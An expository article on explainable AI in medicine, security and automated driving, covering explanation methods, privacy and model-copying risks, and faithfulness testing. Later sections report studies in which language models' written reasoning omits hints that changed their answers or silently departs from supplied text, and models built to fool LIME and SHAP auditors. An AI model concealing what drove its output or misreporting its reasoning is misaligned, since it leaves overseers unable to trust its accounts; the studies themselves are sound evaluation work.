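# Explainable AI in healthcare, security and autonomous driving: useful explanations without leaking models or data

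## Who needs an explanation, and what has to stay confidential

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research and engineering that tries to show people why an AI model produced a particular output. It does this through explanations, which give information beyond the output itself. Doctors, network security analysts and the people who supervise automated cars have reason to want explanations because they act on the outputs of models they cannot inspect and may have to answer for the results. But the extra information an explanation discloses can concern other people or belong to the company that built the model.

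Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, involves both a need for explanation and a need for confidentiality. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that gives hospital patients a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company counted 731 hospitals using the current version in August 2025. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital group Mass General Brigham trained its own copy on about 250,000 past patient encounters, after Epic had fixed the model's design and list of inputs.

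Suppose a patient's score jumps and the doctor asks why. The score alone is little help, since a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A fuller answer has to come from the model, whose design belongs to Epic, and may depend on comparing the patient with others whose records the hospital holds. Epic makes the full details of the model's development available to its customers, which include the hospital but not the patient.

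### Why nobody can read the model like a rulebook

A model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers describing a case, such as a patient's age, temperature and blood results, and returns an output, such as a risk score. Adjustable numbers in the function, called parameters, determine how much each input counts and how the inputs combine. To train the model, a computer runs it on past cases with known outcomes, called the training data, measures how far its outputs are from those outcomes, changes the parameters to shrink the error, and repeats this many times. At Mass General Brigham, the training data were the records of adults seen at the group's hospitals between January and May 2023, along with whether each had met a standard definition of sepsis.

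People write the rules that conventional software follows. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) point out in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that an expert can trace the logic behind a particular result even in a complicated program. For example, a simple hospital alarm might go off whenever a patient's temperature passes 38 °C and heart rate passes 90, and anyone can read that rule and argue with it. Training an AI model instead produces a set of parameters, with no written rules to read.

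How much this matters depends on the kind of model. Epic's first sepsis model was a regression, which essentially gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results, so someone with the list of weights could work out a score by hand. The current version combines many decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests. A payment-fraud model in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) has the same form, with 250 trees of up to six tests in a row. Each tree can end in up to 64 ways, so the model has up to 16,000 end points. Reading any single tree would give a person little idea of the total score.

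A neural network is even less like a rulebook. It passes the inputs through layers of small units, often called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple function and passes on the result. The network learns millions of parameters, none of which is a readable rule about, for example, fever. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) contrasts neural networks with older AI, which worked with explicit symbols and chains of reasoning. It attributes the networks' opacity to their size and to the abstract form in which they represent their inputs.

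Researchers disagree about how long this obstacle will last. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues from work at the research company Goodfire that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he offers this as a working hypothesis. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic has moved its interpretability team away from the long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms and towards safety work that should produce results sooner. Even if Cammarata is right, a doctor with a deteriorating patient has no time to study neurons. Someone has to turn the model's calculations into a short explanation, and what it should include depends on who is asking.

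### Four recipients

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who receive explanations by their knowledge and goals. Its four groups correspond to the practitioner, the affected person, the developer, and the auditor or investigator.

Practitioners are the people who act on a model's output in their work, such as clinicians, security analysts, and the safety drivers or remote operators of automated vehicles. They usually know their field well but little about the model, and they want to know what to do now. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes alerts that nurses at two emergency departments in San Diego receive from COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. Each alert lists the model's top reasons, and the nurse picks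 a reply: no suspicion of infection, treatment already under way, or an immediate message to the doctor. An explanation is useful to this nurse to the extent that it helps with that choice.

Clinicians do ask for such reasons. For *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 nurses, doctors and other clinicians in one Pennsylvania health system. They asked for, among other things, trends in vital signs and an explanation of which variables drive a prediction. All of them had less than ten years' experience on hospital wards, so longer-serving staff may want something else. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* lists opacity as one of several complaints, alongside frequent false alarms, complexity and low perceived precision.

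*Progress in sepsis prediction models* argues that clinicians can use a model safely without knowing in detail how it was built, provided they understand its false alarms, alert threshold and calibration (for example, whether about 20% of patients with a stated risk of 20% develop sepsis). When Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of four health systems to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients above it had sepsis. A nurse who knows these figures has reason to doubt any alert. The advice is good but incomplete, because the nurse also needs information about the patient to judge whether a particular alert is false.

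The affected person is the patient, the customer whose payment a bank has blocked, or the passenger or pedestrian whom an automated car has put at risk. Dhar and colleagues assume that affected people know little about the field or the technology. According to *GFGE* (2026), they want to know why an outcome occurred and what could change it. The blocked customer can act on an answer to the second question, such as a counterfactual, which describes a similar case for which the model would have given a different output. A patient who already has sepsis has less to gain from such an answer and may care more about whether the treatment was justified.

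Developers use explanations to look for faults. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), researchers there thought some of the health data behind the predictions of Epic's earlier sepsis model may have encoded what clinicians already suspected. Wong and colleagues list the model's use of antibiotics as an input among the possible causes of its poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics has usually already thought of infection, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to be of much use. An explanation that listed "antibiotics ordered" first would therefore point a developer to a defect, but a nurse might well find it reassuring.

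Auditors and investigators review a decision afterwards and have to assign responsibility. In the fraud system, compliance officers require tamper-evident logs to reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked payment, while the analysts want quick, clear reasons to help them decide whether to lift the block. Kuznietsov and colleagues expect explanations of automated driving to help regulators and insurers judge due diligence and liability after an accident. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality such readers demand can conflict with the simplicity that end-users want. A hospital or bank may therefore need more than one explanation of the same output.

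One person can hold several of these roles, and other lists divide them differently. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists five roles, adding the deployer, the organisation that puts the model into use. In the sepsis case the deployer is the hospital, and it matters here mainly because it can decide what everyone else gets to see.

### Four things that may need protection

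Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, write an explanation as

e(x) = φ(f_D, x; R)

Here x is the record in question, such as one patient's chart, f_D is the model f after training on the data D, and φ is the method that computes the explanation. R is anything else the method uses, such as a reference set of other people's records or examples from the training data. An explanation can leak information about any of these.

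Training records come under D, and often under R as well. They belong to people who have no part in the present case and never asked for an explanation. In an example from Allana and colleagues, a model that detects lung cancer learns from patients' chest X-rays. An outsider who could establish that a particular person's scan was among them might learn that the person had been a patient at the clinic. Some explanation methods even display past cases outright. Automated cars gather such records on the street, where their cameras pick up faces and number plates. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations* that a more detailed explanation is more informative but may also allow more direct inferences about individuals in the training data. They add that the same techniques could help people detect that someone has trained a model on their data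 without permission.

The record x also needs protection, because a leak directly harms the person whose case the explanation concerns. A patient may share an explanation, or a thief may take it from storage. This risk is easy to overlook because the doctor who asks for the explanation normally has the patient's chart open already. Oksuz and colleagues review several attacks that start from a report that a system produced for somebody else. They therefore treat the report as sensitive data, and ask anyone who assesses the risk to name three parties: the caller who requests the explanation, the data subject whose record it concerns, and the adversary. In the sepsis case, the doctor is the caller, the patient is the data subject, and the adversary could be anyone who later gets hold of the report.

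The model, f, is usually a commercial asset. If a competitor can build a working copy from its answers and explanations, the vendor loses what it spent on design, and a hospital or bank that trained its own version loses that work too. Of the 25 studies in the review, 13 concern this kind of copying. Copying also puts patients at risk, because an attacker can use the copy to prepare attacks on the people in the training data.

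Intruders most want to know a security tool's detection logic, meaning which signs raise an alarm and at what level. If a few explanations show which behaviour to avoid, an intruder doesn't need a copy of the whole model. A successful attack harms the organisation and the customers whose data it holds. In a presentation for the American standards agency NIST, Vassilev lists explainability and robustness against attack as qualities that no system can maximise at the same time. Vassilev states this as a general rule, and the slide doesn't include an estimate of how much a given explanation weakens security. The sepsis model has no comparable opponent, because patients gain nothing by hiding an infection from it.

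In most of these cases, the people who benefit from an explanation are not the ones a leak would hurt. In healthcare, a better explanation helps the doctor and the current patient, while former patients bear part of the risk.

### Hours, minutes and seconds

The three settings differ in how long a practitioner has to take in an explanation and in what a mistake costs.

| Setting | Time to act | Cost of a missed case | Cost of a false alarm |
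|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Minutes to hours | Late treatment, higher risk of death | Needless tests and antibiotics, staff who stop heeding alerts |
| Network security | Minutes per alarm | An intruder stays inside the network | Lost analyst time, interrupted legitimate work |
| Automated driving | Seconds | Injury or death | Needless braking or an abrupt handover to the driver |

Sepsis is urgent by medical standards. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the Epic model's median warning time ranged from about two to ten hours across the systems that Wong and colleagues studied, which gives a clinician time to open the chart, examine the patient, order another test and check the explanation against the patient's condition.

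A security analyst has less time for each case, mainly because there are so many. Payment fraud detection, a related field, gives an idea of the volume. The system in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, about 0.08% of them fraudulent. At its stated accuracy, it would flag roughly 3,900 transactions a day, about 1,100 of them wrongly. Spending five minutes on each flagged transaction would take about 330 hours of work a day. For most of these alarms, even an accurate explanation is worse than none if it takes ten minutes to read.

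A driver may have no time to read an explanation. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe level 3 automation, in which the driver may attend to something else while the car drives but must be ready to take over at any moment. At 100 km/h the car covers about 28 metres every second, so a driver who has to take over needs something closer to a warning than to an account of the model's reasoning. At levels 4 and 5 the occupants no longer need to stand by, and the main readers of detailed explanations are developers and, after a crash, investigators who can spend weeks on them.

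Two questions remain open in healthcare, security and autonomous driving. The first is whether explanations make decisions safer, since a list of reasons that helps a nurse dismiss one false alarm could make another more convincing. The second is whether a hospital, security team or carmaker can give each recipient a useful explanation without giving unauthorized people access to the training records, the individual's own record, the model or the detection logic.

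## How explanations are computed and when they misreport the model

Hospitals, banks and carmakers can compute an explanation in several ways, which sometimes give different accounts of the same output. A made-up sepsis model with three inputs makes the differences easy to follow:

risk score = 0.30 × lactate + 0.02 × heart rate + 0.01 × age

Lactate builds up in the blood when the body's tissues run short of oxygen. The average patient in this example has a lactate of 1.5 millimoles per litre, a heart rate of 80 beats a minute and an age of 60, which gives a score of 0.45 + 1.60 + 0.60 = 2.65. A new patient has a lactate of 4.0, a heart rate of 110 and an age of 70, which gives a score of 1.20 + 2.20 + 0.70 = 4.10. An alarm goes off because this score is above the threshold of 3.5.

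Anyone can read this model's three weights, so it doesn't need an explanation method, but that also makes it useful for checking what each method reports. In practice, people mostly use these methods on models they cannot read. An explanation computed afterwards for a model that wasn't designed to be readable is called a post-hoc explanation.

### Gradients and heat maps

A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one input changes slightly. To compute it, a program needs the patient's record and access to the model's parameters. It runs the record through the model to get the output, then works backwards to the inputs, much as in training. This produces one number per input and takes about as much computation as a few predictions. Nguyen and colleagues trace the method to image classification, where a high value marks a pixel that strongly affects the output.

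The gradients for the new patient are the weights: 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01. Lactate ranks first only because of the units. If the hospital recorded heart rate in beats per second, its weight would be 1.2 and heart rate would rank first. A common remedy is to multiply each gradient by the input's value, which gives 1.20, 2.20 and 0.70. Heart rate now ranks first, although a patient with an average heart rate would still get 1.60 of those 2.20 points.

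Integrated Gradients is a method that compares the record x with a baseline record x′. It averages the gradient along a straight line between the two and multiplies the result by the difference in the input:

attribution of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. An attribution is a score for how much each input, or each region of an image, contributed to the output. These attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline. They are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.10 when the baseline is the average patient. Nguyen and colleagues note that the baseline is often zero. In this example, a zero baseline gives 1.20, 2.20 and 0.70 again. Zero is a reasonable baseline for a pixel, where it means black, but not for heart rate, where it means the patient is dead.

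For images, a person can do little with a separate number for every pixel. Suppose the patient also has a chest X-ray, and a neural network scores it for pneumonia, a common cause of sepsis. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe a way to show which part of the picture raised the score. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and record in a grid, called a feature map, where each filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps A¹, A², … from the last such layer and gives each one a weight, the average gradient of the score y over the map's Z cells:

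α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

heat map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The second line adds up the weighted maps, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so that only regions that raise the score remain. The program then stretches the result over the X-ray as a coloured overlay. This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which Selvaraju and colleagues estimate is roughly a tenth of the computation needed to cover up patches of the image one by one. The map is coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells in two of the networks they used. They point out that it can pick out a cat in a photograph without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat". A doctor who sees the lower left lung highlighted learns where the evidence was, but not whether the network responded to fluid, a rib or a cable.

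### LIME

LIME needs no access to the parameters. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it as a way to explain any classifier by imitating it near a single case. The program makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and gives the copies most like the original the most weight. It then fits a simple model g, usually a short weighted sum, to the results. Formally, it looks for the g that minimises

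Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π_x(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short. For text the copies leave out words, and for images they grey out patches.

On the sepsis score, LIME recovers the weights 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01 because the score is a weighted sum. If LIME were limited to two inputs, it would leave out age. In 2016, an explanation based on 5,000 altered copies of the input took under three seconds on a laptop for a model of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

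LIME can misreport a model that is not a weighted sum. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that gives 0.40 extra points to anyone with a lactate above 2 and a heart rate above 100. If the copies stay close to the new patient, they all get the extra points and LIME does not reveal the rule. If the copies vary more widely, some do not get the points and the fitted weights go up. Someone has to choose the width of the neighbourhood, and the copies are random, so a second run can give a different list. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook these sources of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the copies and showing users the result, which would at least flag the worst cases.

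### Shapley values

A Shapley value is an attribution that averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on it a widely used set of methods called SHAP. Let F be the set of all inputs, and let f(S) be the output the model would give on average if only the inputs in S were known. The value for input i is

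φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the set, and the first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the sepsis score, an unknown input can simply take its average value, which gives eight results:

| Known inputs | Score |
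|---|---|
| None | 2.65 |
| Lactate | 3.40 |
| Heart rate | 3.25 |
| Age | 2.75 |
| Lactate and heart rate | 4.00 |
| Lactate and age | 3.50 |
| Heart rate and age | 3.35 |
| All three | 4.10 |

For lactate, the formula gives ⅓(3.40 − 2.65) + ⅙(4.00 − 3.25) + ⅙(3.50 − 2.75) + ⅓(4.10 − 3.35) = 0.75. The same formula gives 0.60 for heart rate and 0.10 for age. The three values add up to 1.45, the difference between the patient's 4.10 and the average of 2.65.

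Lactate adds 0.75 in every row because the model is a sum, and in such models an input's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from its average. Averaging over orderings matters when inputs interact. Under the rule with the 0.40 bonus, lactate adds 0.75 if it is included before heart rate and 1.15 if it is included after, so its Shapley value is 0.95. Heart rate's value rises to 0.80 because each input gets half the bonus.

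Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of additive attributions has all three of these properties: the values add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. Computing these values exactly requires a score for every combination of inputs. Three inputs need eight scores, and each further input doubles the number, so 30 inputs would need more than a billion. SHAP programs therefore sample some of the combinations or use shortcuts for particular types of model. Many of these shortcuts treat the inputs as independent. Patients with high lactate often have a fast heart rate as well, so treating the two as independent means scoring combinations that hospitals rarely see.

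### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) treats finding a counterfactual, a similar case with a different output, as a minimisation. For a record x and a wanted output y′, the program searches for the new record x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the penalty for missing the wanted output, and the program raises λ until the miss is small enough. The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies between patients:

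d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a patient's value and the middle value for input k.

To silence the alarm, the new patient's score has to fall by 0.60, from 4.10 to 3.5. Lowering lactate by 2.0, to 2.0, would be enough, since 0.30 × 2.0 = 0.60. So would lowering heart rate to 80 or age to 10. Dividing each change by the feature's typical variation, say 0.8 for lactate, 10 for heart rate and 12 for age, gives distances of 2.5, 3.0 and 5.0. Lactate has the smallest distance, so the program returns "if lactate had been 2.0, there would have been no alarm". If lactate typically varied by only 0.5, its distance would be 4.0 and the program would return the heart rate instead. Because the choice of distance determines which true statement the doctor sees, the 2017 paper recommends offering several counterfactuals.

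The search takes many steps, usually from several starting points, but standard optimisation software handles it quickly even for large networks. Its results describe the model rather than the patient's body, so a drug that slowed the patient's heart to 80 would stop the alarm without treating the infection. With images, a change too small to see can also flip a network's output. Such a change is a valid solution to the minimisation but gives a radiologist no useful information.

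### Similar cases and prototypes

Doctors often reason from past patients, and a program can help by finding the records closest to the current one and showing how those patients fared. It might show five patients with similar readings, three of whom turned out to have sepsis. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoDash, a method that picks a small weighted set of past examples to represent all the cases with the same output. Such methods need a store of real records, and explanation methods in general differ in how much they leak about the people in the training data.

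A list of similar cases is a post-hoc explanation, since the model may have reached its output in some other way. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) builds the comparison into the network. Its model, ProtoPNet, turns an image into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers, and compares every patch with a set of stored prototypes. If the squared distance between a patch and a prototype is D, their similarity is log((D + 1)/(D + ε)), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network keeps the highest similarity score for each prototype and adds up the weighted scores to choose a class. In the paper's example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for similarity to that species' head and 1.447 for similarity to a Brewer's sparrow's head.

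During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from the training images, so a user can look at it. In a hospital, that patch would be part of another patient's scan. The network also compares patches using its internal numbers, so a doctor looking at two matched patches may not see what they have in common.

### Concepts

A concept-based explanation uses named categories that people recognise. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to grade arthritis from knee X-rays in two steps. It first estimates ten features that radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then computes the grade from those ten numbers alone. A radiologist who thinks the "bone spur" is a flaw in the image can correct the number and see the new grade. A sepsis model built this way might first estimate "poor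 circulation" from the raw readings and then use the estimate in its score. CW-Net uses categories such as "approaching stopped vehicle" for automated driving.

Once the network is trained, an explanation takes no computation beyond the prediction. The extra work comes earlier, when experts label the concepts in the training data. Reading the concepts out of an ordinary network afterwards works less well. When Koh and colleagues did this with the knee X-rays, the typical error in the concepts was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the networks they had trained on the labels.

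### Text from a language model

Language models, which generate text one piece at a time, can explain another model's output or their own answer. The input is the patient's record and a question, the output is ordinary prose, and the computation needed grows with the length of the text. Many recent models also write intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer.

For the new patient, a language model might write that the score is high because of a lactate of 4.0 and a fast heart rate. This happens to be right, but both are textbook signs of sepsis, and a language model could produce the same sentence without any information about the three weights. The way it generates text does not tie its explanation to the calculation of the score, whereas a gradient is at least computed from the scoring model's parameters.

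### How researchers test faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to a reader. The explanation "high lactate" would look plausible to almost any doctor, even if the model did not use lactate.

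The most common test deletes the inputs the explanation ranks highest and runs the model again. Replacing the new patient's lactate with the average lowers the score to 3.35, while replacing heart rate lowers it to 3.50 and replacing age only to 4.00, in line with the Shapley values. A related test keeps only the top inputs and checks whether they reproduce the output. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use a fuller version in which a program removes or adds inputs in order of importance and measures the area under the resulting curve. They designed a method to optimise this area directly. Their attributions also did well on other measures, which matters because a method optimised for one test may do well only on that test.

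*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied deletion tests to text models, including one that made triage decisions. LIME and SHAP consistently beat random rankings. Ranking words by removing them one at a time worked poorly when the model was very confident, because no single word changed the output by more than 0.01, and filler words ranked higher as a result. The methods that removed words in groups ranked the three main signs of a stroke first.

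Deletion, like LIME and SHAP, replaces some of a record's inputs. The altered record may not resemble any real patient, so the model's output for it may be a poor guide to how the model behaves on real patients.

Another test, proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), scrambles a network's parameters and computes the heat map again. Scrambling erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on that learning. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were independent of the parameters, even though they had scored well on other measures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result depends on the images. In its tests, Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer.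 A failed check is therefore a reason to suspect a method on a particular task, and passing on one set of images does not mean the method would pass on X-rays.

The two-object pictures are an example of a stronger kind of test, in which researchers know the cause beforehand. Such tests can also catch simple mistakes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a programming error that reversed the sign of every LIME explanation, making inputs that raised the score appear to lower it. The developers now check for this error by running LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one input. A hospital could run the same check on the three-input sepsis score.

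Researchers can also create known causes inside a large model by changing an internal signal and measuring how the output changes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 internal features of a language model. The correlation between the size of the SHAP scores and the size of the measured effects was about 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for sign, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down, was close to zero. These were internal features rather than inputs such as a patient's blood results, but the finding is a reason not to read much into the sign of a SHAP score.

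### When faithful explanations disagree

The sepsis score has only three weights, and the methods already disagree about it:

| Method | Lactate | Heart rate | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 1.20 | 2.20 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A deletion test does not settle the matter, because its result depends on what replaces the deleted input. Heart rate matters most if the replacement is zero, which supports the second row, but lactate matters most if the replacement is the average, which supports the third. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds the same problem among published criteria, which can rank two explanations of one output in opposite orders. Each row correctly answers a different question. A doctor normally wants to know how this patient differs from others, which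 favours the Shapley values, but few screens that list "top reasons" show what comparison they are based on.

Attributions of this kind cannot answer some questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, as both SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

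Suppose a doctor wants to use lactate's score to tell whether a little more lactate would raise or lower the risk. Let sensitivity be the chance of being right about a model in which it lowers the risk, and specificity the chance of being right about one in which it raises it. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each. The theorem states that, across all the models the doctor might be facing,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

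so in the worst case the doctor does no better than the coin. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the patient but differ far away by just enough to get the same score. For instance, a network might learn that risk rises with lactate up to 3 and then falls, perhaps because doctors treated the sickest patients in the training data at once. At 4.0 the patient's risk is still above average, so lactate gets a positive score, although a higher lactate would bring the risk down.

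The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to bend in this way. That includes ordinary neural networks but not weighted sums, so the Shapley values for the made-up score are safe to read. Bilodeau and colleagues checked in two ways whether the worst case is rare. For a very simple family of curves, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, computed attributions for 20 cases per network, and compared these with what the model did when an input moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did well on images.

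This affects published medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. To learn how higher lactate would change the model's score, the hospital can score the patient at lactate levels of 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions can also fail on very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and finds that scoring correlated inputs as a group helps. Lactate and heart rate would be natural inputs to group.

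### Explanations that hide what a model uses

The errors described so far were accidental, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) produced them deliberately in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Using data on criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German loan applicants, they built classifiers that made decisions purely on race or gender, but whose LIME and SHAP explanations pointed to harmless inputs. This worked because both methods probe a model with artificial records, and a model can behave differently on those than on real ones.

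An auditor therefore cannot clear a model by reading explanations, least of all when the vendor has a reason to hide something. Counterfactuals have the same limitation. The 2017 paper on them notes that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that it had no effect. For finding bias, the paper recommends large-scale statistics, which are drawn from the model's actual decisions rather than from explanations of them.

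### What written reasoning leaves out

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a language model's reasoning as faithful if the information in the question reaches the answer through the written steps. The steps must be enough to determine the answer, include everything relevant, and be necessary, so that changing them changes the answer. If the answer stays the same whatever the steps contain, the model did not use them to reach it.

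In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, then checked the reasoning in cases where the hint had changed the answer. The hint was mentioned in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

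How often the reasoning mentioned the hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. It did so 79.4% of the time when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. Hospital records contain many earlier assessments and opinions from senior colleagues. If these results carry over, a model could take its answer from a consultant's note and present it as a conclusion from the blood tests.

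The percentages are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as a mention. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026. In both tests, however, reasoning often omitted a decisive influence, and the rate for one model was a poor guide to the rate for another.

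Practitioners may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products show only the final answer. A rough keyword count by Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in more detail. A hospital that wants to check such explanations needs the full reasoning, not just the answer on the screen.

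Reasoning can also mislead when it mentions the deciding factor. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave three models tasks that required them to stick to a supplied text, including texts that conflicted with what the models would otherwise write. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning on the conflicting texts, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's layout and departing from the text without saying so. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of cases. Claude's reasoning would seem responsible to a reader, who would not notice that the model had done a different task without seeing the original instruction.

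Other tests don't use hints. Some edit the model's written steps to see whether its answer changes, and others remove the knowledge behind a step from the model itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that the two approaches are related but not interchangeable. It also finds that the available checks on such measures are still tied to particular tasks, so nobody can yet certify a model's reasoning as faithful in general.

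### Readable models instead of explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of the creators of ProtoPNet, argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) sets out her case. A separate explanation model differs from the original, so there is always reason to doubt that it accounts for what the original did. A readable model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation. Rudin also argues that with some extra work people can usually build a readable model that performs about as well, and she denies that there is a general trade-off between readability and accuracy.

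The first part of the argument is strong. Even Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model. Most objections are to the second part. Readable models take expert time to build, and critics say that for some image tasks, such as reading scans or driving a car, no readable model is as accurate as an unreadable one.

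On tabular data, the performance gap between opaque and readable models is small. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compared an opaque model, which had an AUC of 0.917, with a readable one that adds up a separate curve for each input, which had an AUC of 0.900. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the readable model misranked about 17 more pairs per thousand. The paper still leans against Rudin, because predictors rebuilt from the explanations alone came close to the opaque model, which suggests that little was lost by explaining it. That is a fair point about the typical case, but it doesn't help with a model built to deceive, or with a doctor who needs to know exactly why one patient set off the alarm.

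Accuracy results on images are mixed. In Koh and colleagues' study, the best concept models had a typical error of 0.418 on knee X-rays, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best concept model misnamed 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a review of medical imaging, reports that several prototype models match opaque ones on their own benchmarks but are more complex to design and train.

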